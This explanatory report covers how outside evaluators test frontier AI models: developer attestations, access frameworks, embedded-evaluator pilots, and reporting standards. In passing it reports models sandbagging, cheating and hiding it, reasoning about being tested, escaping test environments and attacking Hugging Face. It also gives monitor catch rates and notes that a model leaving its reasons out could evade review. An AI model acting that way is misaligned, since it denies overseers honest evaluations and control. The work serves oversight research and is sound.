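| It had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. | METR's review could miss deliberate underperformance. |
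| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. | OpenAI's own tests might show much higher capability. |
| It knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. | METR's time horizon could be far below what OpenAI's staff achieved. |

The statements about reasoning matter because a model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used another AI model to review 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff found GPT-5 reasoning about being tested, however, and in one run it correctly named the exact task. METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures, so it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results. METR thought faking them would have required an unlikely leap in capability or in the ability to hide reasoning, and it ruled out such a leap partly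 because of what OpenAI had told it.

The automated review also depends on OpenAI's word. In the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR reported that a similar monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If a model sandbagged in five runs and wrote down its reasons each time, such a monitor would miss all five about once in 2,500 cases, assuming its misses were independent. An imperfect monitor can therefore be good enough for a model that sandbags often and writes down its reasons, but it is useless against a model that has learned to leave them out. OpenAI's statement about training is meant to rule out that possibility, and METR could not confirm the statement by reading more transcripts.

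METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had reached in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also acknowledged that the test came late. If METR had found a serious risk from theft of the model or from its use inside OpenAI, the best time to act would already have passed.

The November follow-up used a longer list of statements. OpenAI added that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of the statements and had assumed they were true. It sent its questions on 5 November, got answers to the most critical ones on 10 November and shared a draft report on 14 November, which left little time for checking.

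OpenAI also changed one of its answers between GPT-5, when it stated that it knew of no technique that drastically improved performance, and November, when it stated that it had shared any such technique with METR. The second statement could be true even if such techniques exist, and neither statement covers techniques that improve performance moderately.

The November evaluation also shows the value of a simple disclosure. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR did so for its main results. An evaluator with only the outputs might have attributed any drop in performance to the model's limits.

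### GPT-5.6 Sol: more weight on the developer

For GPT-5, METR had a usable measurement and relied on OpenAI's statements to rule out ways the measurement might be misleading. In June 2026, METR (2026) had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because of the cheating, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI in place of its own test. METR concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

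METR also concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the higher of two danger thresholds that OpenAI uses for AI self-improvement. In its system card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that no GPT-5.6 model reaches even the lower threshold, "High". METR's published conclusion does not cover that claim.

METR took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report this much cheating and concealment, it would probably notice something worse. This assumes that OpenAI does not train the chain of thought to look innocent, monitors its internal use of the model well and tells METR about incidents. METR warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to a company's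 internal systems. METR had just tried such access in its four-company pilot. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), this access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

### What stands behind a formal statement

When an evaluator relies on a developer's attestation, readers of the evaluation still have to trust the developer, because a company willing to mislead the public could also mislead an evaluator. Someone who doubts OpenAI's account of GPT-5 may turn to METR for an independent view, but METR's conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's answers.

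Defenders of this view can reply that lying in a formal statement is riskier than giving a vague assurance. A written answer to a precise question commits the developer to a claim that an employee, a leaked document or a later investigation could contradict. The developer could then face legal claims, depending on the law and the contract, and evaluators might stop believing it. A developer that expects to work with the same evaluators on its next model has a good reason to answer carefully.

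This reply is strongest when the statement is specific and other people can see it, but for GPT-5 they could see only a summary. Lucas Sato, who answered questions on the forum LessWrong about METR's report, said that METR had redacted further details and specific language from the checklist, though no redaction affected its conclusions. An OpenAI employee who read the public summary might not be able to tell whether the original answer was false. Words such as "directly" and "drastically" also leave room for argument about what counts as a false answer.

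Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, because a developer can attest only to what it knows. When METR published its assessment of Sol on 26 June 2026, it counted OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring as a good sign. But in late May, OpenAI had missed at least one chance to notice that its agents were getting out of their test environments.

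## The view that evaluators need deep, confidential access

People who favour deep, confidential access want qualified outsiders to examine training records, internal test results and monitoring logs for themselves, then publish their conclusions while keeping sensitive details private. An outsider who could read OpenAI's monitoring records might have spotted what the company missed in late May.

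### Why the access should be private

Some of the facts that evaluators need would be harmful if made public. An evaluator could use a list of weaknesses in a model's filters to judge how easily people could get round them, but an attacker could use the same list to do so. Other facts are commercially valuable. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples, and says that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

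Most readers also could learn little from the raw material. Even METR could interpret GPT-5's transcripts only because it knew something about how OpenAI had trained the model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies in other industries already give outsiders deep, confidential access. A company opens its accounts to a financial auditor, who publishes an opinion on them without publishing the accounts in full detail. Companies also show sensitive information to possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers hired to break into their computer systems. The comparison is weaker for standards, because financial auditors work to long-established rules, while standards for AI evaluators were still new in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees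 financial auditors, which could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the first full argument for deeper access in 2024. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an evaluator with black-box access sees only a tiny sample of its behaviour. The result depends on how well the evaluator guesses which inputs to try. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanation may not match what produced the answer. An evaluator who finds a failure often can't trace its cause.

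White-box access lets evaluators compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input or an internal value would change the model's output. Evaluators can then search with less guesswork for inputs that bring out a hidden capability. If this search also fails, the capability is more likely to be absent. Outside-the-box information helps evaluators choose which tests to run, find the source of a fault and judge whether the developer took reasonable care.

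Casper and colleagues also addressed developers' fears of leaks. A developer can let evaluators run white-box tools through an API, so that the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. It can also have evaluators work on its premises and bind them by contract, as companies in other industries do with auditors.

Their case relied heavily on research on models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had still not piloted white-box access on a closed model. The claim that white-box access has an advantage for evaluating the most capable commercial models was therefore partly an extrapolation.

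### Three kinds of access

By then the discussion had moved on to how much access evaluators should get, and two detailed frameworks, both co-written by Casper, appeared in the same month.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They sort the information from the developer into four types, each with three levels of disclosure. In their scheme, dual-use information has both legitimate and harmful uses, and a system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives its model.

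| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and websites; dual-use topics included | Share of the data that is dual-use; estimate of how much got past the filters | Detailed composition; how the developer chose and generated data; controlled searches of the datasets |
| Deployment configurations | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Settings that affect its output; non-public details of its access to tools and data | Design of the scaffold |
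| Internal evaluations | Statements about conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation methods | Test methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards and known vulnerabilities | Design of the filters and how well they perform | Direct access to the filters; safety training data; rules for employees' access |

Suppose a model fails a virology test. With minimal disclosure, the developer says that it excluded virology papers from training, which makes it more believable that the model lacks the knowledge. With substantial disclosure, the developer adds that an estimated 5% of the papers got past its filter. If it tried to exclude 100,000 papers, the model still trained on about 5,000 of them, so the failure is less convincing evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. With comprehensive disclosure, the evaluator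 can search the training data for papers that cover the failed questions and, if it finds any, try harder to elicit the knowledge.

Charnock and colleagues then combine the three kinds of access into three levels, which they also match to EU rules on "appropriate" access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including earlier and helpful-only versions; read the chain of thought; turn filters on and off | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
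| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data, change how it selects words, and see word probabilities and the filters' responses | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal values, set their own training objective and test the filters separately | More than 20 working days | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

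Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to reveal only obvious problems. At AL2, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and attack its safeguards more precisely. AL3 would probably give the most accurate results. They think leading companies could clearly offer AL2 now, because companies had already given someone each of its main elements, and ordinary technical and legal protections would address most of the security risk.

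The names of the levels are only a rough guide to what evaluators learn. AL1 is described as providing minimal information, but it includes the design and performance of the filters, which the scheme itself classes as substantial. AL2, described as providing substantial information, adds nothing about training data, because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. An evaluator with AL2 could therefore fine-tune the model but still have no way to check for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions.

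### Time

An evaluator with three days of excellent access may learn less than one with a month of ordinary access. Charnock and colleagues say that with one to three weeks, evaluators mostly rely on existing tests and simple prompting. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Evaluators have often had less time than the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. It could see the model's chain of thought in only two of those environments.

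Giving evaluators more time also has drawbacks. The developer needs staff to support them and may have to delay the release. If it keeps training the model in the meantime, the version the evaluators receive may differ from the one it eventually releases.

The three kinds of access affect one another. If a developer hands over hundreds of pages of internal results a few days before the deadline, the evaluators won't be able to use most of them. Deeper model access can make up for some lost time. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, on average. An evaluator who can only sample its answers has a 37% chance of never seeing the forbidden one in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator can see the probabilities of possible next words, a single request may be enough to reveal the 0.1% chance. Seeing these probabilities helps less with long answers, because the model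 could word them in countless ways.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) even if they had the full training dataset.

### What an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues start from what readers want to know, which is how far they can trust the result. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

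| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what one system is like, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about the risks across the company, relying less on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | More about the full range of systems, procedures and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
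| AAL-4 | As above, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's GPT-5 evaluation seems closest to AAL-1 because it covered one model and relied partly on OpenAI's statements. METR would have needed AAL-4 to rule out that OpenAI had misled it, but Brundage and colleagues say the methods for AAL-4 don't exist yet. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on those methods.

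The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would examine whole companies because a model is only one source of risk. Risk also depends on the computing hardware and on how the company makes decisions, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an evaluator might correctly find that a model can't escape a test environment, but the company's engineers might be running the same model with more tools and wider permissions.

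The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would interview staff and see model internals, computing budgets and records of decisions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if those conditions changed. A company that gave its model a new tool might therefore lose some favourable findings until the auditors reassessed the model.

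The paper has dozens of authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would have more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. Not every author endorses every claim.

### Where the two frameworks disagree

The two frameworks can give very different ratings to the same evaluation. Suppose a team spends six weeks with full white-box access to one model and reads all the developer's internal reports on it, but never asks how employees use the model. Charnock and colleagues would rate this AL3, the highest level of access. Brundage and colleagues would probably rate it near the bottom of their scale, because the team studied only one system and accepted the company's reports without checking them.

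METR's four-company pilot was roughly the reverse. It covered the companies' monitoring and security as well as their models, which brings it closer to AAL-2. But METR could do much of this without inspecting any model's internal values, so the pilot could still rate fairly low on Charnock and colleagues' scale of model access.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a small update from a leading company, because the update probably adds little risk. But Brundage and colleagues set their target according to how advanced the company is, so by their standard a leading company should aim for AAL-2 even when it changes very little.

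Charnock and colleagues' framework is more useful for estimating what a model can do, since most items on its lists could directly change a score or its interpretation. Brundage and colleagues' framework is better for deciding whether to believe the score and whether the tested model is the one that matters.

### From pledges to agreements

Companies began promising something close to this in September 2026, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. Under the pledge, which Gyges quotes, evaluators should check whether a company keeps to its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors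 regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the companies' interest and set out five conditions for credible evaluations:

- **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, and no payment depends on their findings.
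- **Several viewpoints.** Each company brings in more than one organisation, and lets evaluators say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
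- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering finding doesn't lead to a lawsuit or cost the evaluators their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant employees one to one. Customers' data can be an exception.

The letter names AEF-1, a Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as one example of how to put such conditions into practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, and recommends sharing system prompts, training information, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were among the early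 adopters.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for assessors' work. One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but it also gives the company some influence over when the public hears about the problem.

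Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

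METR soon used such access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have answered this question by testing a released model. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

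OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of their terms.

### The terms compared

The table lists the main terms of the five arrangements, with a dash where a term is unclear. The reinforcement learning run in METR's column is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

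| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and duration** | Six people; the pledge was for ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
| **Systems and records** | "Employee-like" access, including internal tools | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many transcripts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model internals |
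| **Who sets the questions** | Broad role under the pledge | Four claims set out in advance | Agreed topic: OpenAI's own alignment tests | METR, within the chosen run and agreed access | Agreed aim: monitoring and debugging training runs |
| **What OpenAI or Anthropic may redact** | Any non-public information, in the October assessment | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Confidential information |
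| **Citing staff conversations** | – | Only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI has a process for requesting formal statements | Same process | Same process |

The rule on staff conversations could have a large effect. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't pass on what the engineer said, so the public would have to guess what was missing. The conversation would still be valuable because it told Apollo where to look, and the rule gives OpenAI some protection against a report based on an employee's mistake.

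Apollo Research considers the right to explain its limits essential to the deal, and calls this right "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will give that committee a complete, unredacted version of its findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions in its final report.

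Goodfire's pilot opens the internals of a closed company's models to outside interpretability researchers, who study how a model works inside. Charnock and colleagues said in January that nobody had piloted this kind of access for outside evaluations. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

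The other three OpenAI pilots, like Apollo's, are not mainly about capabilities. METR, for example, is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. The evaluators may well find useful evidence about capabilities, for instance if Apollo's training checkpoints prove better at some dangerous task than the final model. But no one has assigned them to produce a better capability estimate.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

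Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, gave NPR reasons to doubt that the November terms met Altman's promise. The assessors had very narrow scopes, and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what employees were worried about. If an employee outside the pre-approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably make some employees hesitate to raise a concern.

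Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. It told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. It also presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the pilots, but he doesn't think they meet Altman's earlier, stronger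 promise.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, even though it has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's point about standards is only partly convincing. The industry had no settled standard for embedded evaluators, but AEF-1 already existed, and the Forum had published its five conditions two months earlier, including direct, one-to-one communication with relevant staff.

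Anthropic's terms look closer to the Forum's conditions on access, but not on redaction. The letter would allow redactions only to protect certain critical interests, whereas Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's October assessment. The difference may be smaller in practice, because those interests include intellectual property. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the redactions covered commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster, and accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify.

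Access is also not enough to make an evaluation good. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test is difficult when the model, the records and the workspace all belong to the company. A second organisation with the same access could repeat the test, which is a practical reason for the Forum's condition that companies bring in several. OpenAI has four, but each is studying something different. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

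## The view that the evidence must be public

Some people think the evidence should be public so that scientists with no tie to the company can read what the evaluators found and draw their own conclusions. If METR and Apollo Research worked inside the same company and reached the same verdict, readers would have more reason to believe it but still couldn't examine the evidence.

### Cotra's argument for evidence transparency

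Ajeya Cotra argued for this view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a few months after running METR's four-company pilot, though she was writing for herself, not METR. She writes about the risk that people lose control of AI, a broader subject than capability testing. At the time, many people were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' promises to slow down, or audit whether companies followed their own safety policies.

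Cotra sees value in that work but thinks the discussion skipped a step, because an evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be wrong, and most of what companies say about loss of control is too vague. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks the industry will need shared technical standards, enforced across companies and countries. A serious discussion of such standards requires knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. She wants evaluators to concentrate on producing this evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

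Suppose a company says it monitors its AI agents. Even if an auditor confirmed this, readers would not know how much the monitors miss. If an evaluator instead staged 100 incidents and published how many the monitors caught, others could use the result regardless of what the company had claimed.

Cotra uses "evidence transparency" to mean publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult scientific questions. She also expects companies to learn from one another's published evidence. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, so their researchers read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a method.

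She also wants to involve outside scientists, who would suffer from a loss of control but have much less to gain than company staff from faster development. She thinks their involvement would probably lead the industry to choose standards that trade off safety and speed very differently. Finally, published evidence would let people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a careless investigation can look just like a careful one, and a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

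METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained how each treated the model's cheating, so readers who disagree with its interpretation can start from the same numbers. They couldn't if METR had published only its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The argument for producing evidence first applies less well to capability tests. A claimed score of 44% on a virology test is precise enough to verify now. But the further claim that a model with this score would give an attacker little help is often as vague as the claims Cotra criticises. She also hopes that companies will learn from one another, but details that help a competitor copy a safety method may also help it build more capable models. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment.

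Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited staff and that companies will insist on some redactions. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. In July, Cotra (2026) had discussed a much more radical idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which, roughly, everyone could see anything and run any experiment that any AI researcher can. Outsiders would no longer depend on an evaluator's choice of evidence, but governments would first have to agree.

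### Tests that other people can repeat

Outsiders can also check a result by running the test again. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She added that a better scaffold could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. Hugging Face hosts models with public weights, so it benefits from demand for them, though her point about scaffolds doesn't depend on that.

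*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that existing assessments differ so much in rigour, scope and reproducibility that it is hard to compare models or follow progress over time.

There is also a case for involving many more researchers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that several developers already share many details with a few organisations, such as government institutes. But a wider pool of reviewers could find mistakes and suggest better methods, since the science is young and pre-release testing is sometimes rushed. In July 2026, METR outlined the access that independent researchers might need to investigate models' tendencies after a misalignment incident.

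Independent researchers leave out important facts too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, reports that most papers since 2024 don't state which reasoning mode the model used. Its checklist has three core items: the exact model name, the reasoning mode, and a claim that fits the model tested. For example, a study of a small, cheap model shouldn't draw conclusions about the most capable ones.

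### What a report on a test should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria, after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers sets of test questions about chemical and biological capabilities, although much of it would suit other fields. The developer's report has to contain all the information the standard requires. For example, if a test's original paper gives human experts' scores and the developer's report doesn't repeat them, the report fails the criterion on those scores.

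The table covers all 28 criteria, with related ones combined.

| Category | What the report gives | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | The capability and threat behind each test | Whether the test is a sensible proxy |
| | Scores that would show the capability is present or absent | How much a high or low score proves |
| | A sample question and answer | How hard and how relevant the test is |
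| **Test and grading** | Number of questions | Whether the test is large enough |
| | Answer format, scoring and any changes to the usual method | Whether the score is comparable with others |
| | Who wrote the answer key, and how they checked it | Whether wrong answers in the key could distort the score |
| | For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed | Whether the score depends on one person's opinion |
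| | For an AI grader: which model, how it graded, whether anyone checked it | Whether the grader is accurate, or favours related models |
| **Elicitation** | Exact model version | Whether the score describes the released model |
| | Safeguards in place and attempts to get round them | Whether refusals lowered the score |
| | Prompts, tools, scaffold and computing limits | Whether the evaluators tried hard enough |
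| **Performance** | Average or best score | What the model does typically, or at its most dangerous |
| | Margin of error and number of runs | Whether a difference could be chance |
| | Results under other conditions | How far the score depends on the setup |
| **Comparison** | For a human baseline: who took part, their scores, their time and resources | Whether "expert level" means relevant experts who had a fair chance |
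| | Without one: the reason, and another comparison | Whether the omission is reasonable, and what the score means |
| **Interpretation** | The conclusion and the evidence for it | Whether one follows from the other |
| | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer moved the goalposts |
| | A forecast for the next few months | How soon the conclusion may go out of date |
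| | Time staff had to consider the results | Whether the developer rushed the decision |
| | Uncertainties and disagreements | Whether the staff were divided |

Some items matter most in combination. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and reaches 63.7% with a better scaffold, more compute and the best of five attempts. If human experts average 62%, as in another of their examples, a reader who saw only the first score would wrongly conclude that the model can't match them.

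A low score can also be informative. An evaluator decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score would be only weak evidence for it. The low score is stronger evidence because a multiple-choice test is probably much easier than the laboratory work it represents. Usually the reverse is true, and a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Readers can't tell which pattern applies unless the report explains how hard the test is.

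A report can meet every STREAM criterion even if the tests are poor, because the criteria measure only how well the developer describes the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a different way to document evaluations, warns that developers could present a high score for complete documentation as proof of good testing. Others may also be unable to repeat a test that used a private model or scaffold, even if the report is detailed.

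### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM calls for little information about the people who ran the test or their relationship with the developer. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want evaluators to report these details too. They drew up a list of items to report from 25 papers and refined it through interviews with ten experts. They then checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against the list, scoring each item 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

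| Item on the audit card | What a reader can check | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications for the choice of method | Whether the reasons are good | 1.10 |
| Assumptions that link the test to the real world | Where the argument could fail | 0.56 |
| Limitations | How far the conclusion extends | 1.30 |
| Who the evaluators are: expertise and background | Whether they are competent, and what could bias them | 0.75 |
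| What they tested: scope, purpose, when the result expires | Whether the result is relevant and still current | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | Whether the score measures the capability | 1.15 |
| Access and resources: model access, time, computing, funding | Whether a failure could be due to a weak attempt | 0.35 |
| Integrity: who chose and paid the evaluators | Whether they had a reason to please the developer | 0.15 |
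| Review: independent checks, contact details, corrections | Whether anyone else looked, and how to report a mistake | 1.10 |

Access and integrity have the two lowest average scores, though readers particularly need information on both when deciding how far to trust an evaluator. No report scored above 1 on either. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and all seven scored zero on integrity. Some evaluators have since become more open about the terms of their evaluations, as Transluce was about its OpenAI pilot.

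The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, which appears as the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is less detailed but covers every kind of evaluator. The network is an international group of government institutes. The guidance recommends that evaluators state at least what the test is for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and whether they have a conflict of interest. The amount of detail should depend on the risk. This minimum has no separate item for how much time or access the evaluators had, so an evaluator could meet it and still leave out why a model failed.

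The guidance shows how the margin of error affects comparisons between models. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its expected score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%. For a second model with 87 correct answers, the range is about 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap so much that the second model may not be better.

### How much developers publish

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so typical reporting was probably worse. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies could comment. All three team members had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports.

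The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

Three examples show how such gaps can mislead readers:

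- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later had the models select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used, but not that the easier version might hide progress. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others.
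- Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory or the ability to plan.

A broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle.

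The fall partly reflects changes in the survey. It included four companies for the first time, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter. Adding new companies can't explain why individual companies' scores fell, however. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators could account for some of this, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used for training, but did not in 2025.

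The index also covers matters such as energy use and data workers' conditions, so a company's total score is a poor measure of how well it reports its capability tests. On evaluation specifically, the index found that companies published plenty of results but often too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers couldn't correct a score for contamination, as in the earlier invented example.

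Readers also need to know what a developer will do about a worrying test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure written promises, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

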